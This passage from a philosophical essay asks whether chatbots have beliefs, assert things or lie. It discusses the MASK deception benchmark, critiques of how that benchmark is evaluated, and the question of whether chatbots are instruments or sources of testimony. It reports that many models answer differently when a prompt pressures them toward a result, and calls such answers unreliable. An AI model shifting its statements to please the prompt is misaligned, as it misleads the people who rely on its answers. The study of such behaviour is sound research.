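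Even if models have beliefs, the test may compare a statement with the wrong belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a prompt can change what a model believes, so that it honestly gives a different answer. A prompt can also lead the model to play a character, which isn't lying. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid both kinds of prompt, but Smith and colleagues think some of Ren's examples remain ambiguous. Chalmers suggests that beliefs belong to a single conversation. If so, the test compares one believer's statement with another's belief, because the pressured and unpressured answers come from separate conversations.

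In one check, after GPT-4o had answered under pressure, the researchers removed the pressure and asked whether it had lied. Its reports matched the test's result in 83.6% of cases. This makes it less likely that the pressure had changed its beliefs, though a system without beliefs could produce the same reports.

### Learning from a system that asserts nothing

A thermometer doesn't assert anything, but you can learn the temperature from it as long as you can read the scale and it is reliable in the conditions where you use it. Testimony is different because the speaker vouches for what she says. If the Londoner tells you that the last tram leaves at 23:40, you can rely on her word without having tested her on other timetables, and you can blame her if she made it up.

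A reader can treat a chatbot as an instrument. If it has been right about tram times whenever anyone checked, and nothing suggests that tonight is different, the reader can know from its output when the last tram leaves. The chatbot doesn't have to understand, believe or assert anything for this to work. Its words don't even need a literal meaning, since on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view readers can supply an ersatz one.

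A chatbot's fluent sentences make it easy to mistake for a person giving testimony. A thermometer shows only temperatures, so you can check its whole range. A chatbot covers many subjects, and one that is reliable about tram times may be very unreliable about tram history while sounding just as confident. Much of its output does originate in people's testimony, but it usually blends many people's words, so you can't tell whom you would be trusting.

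MASK is useful even if models have no beliefs, because it shows that many models answer a question differently when the prompt favours a particular result than when it is neutral. A model without beliefs wouldn't be lying when it did this, but its answers would still be unreliable.
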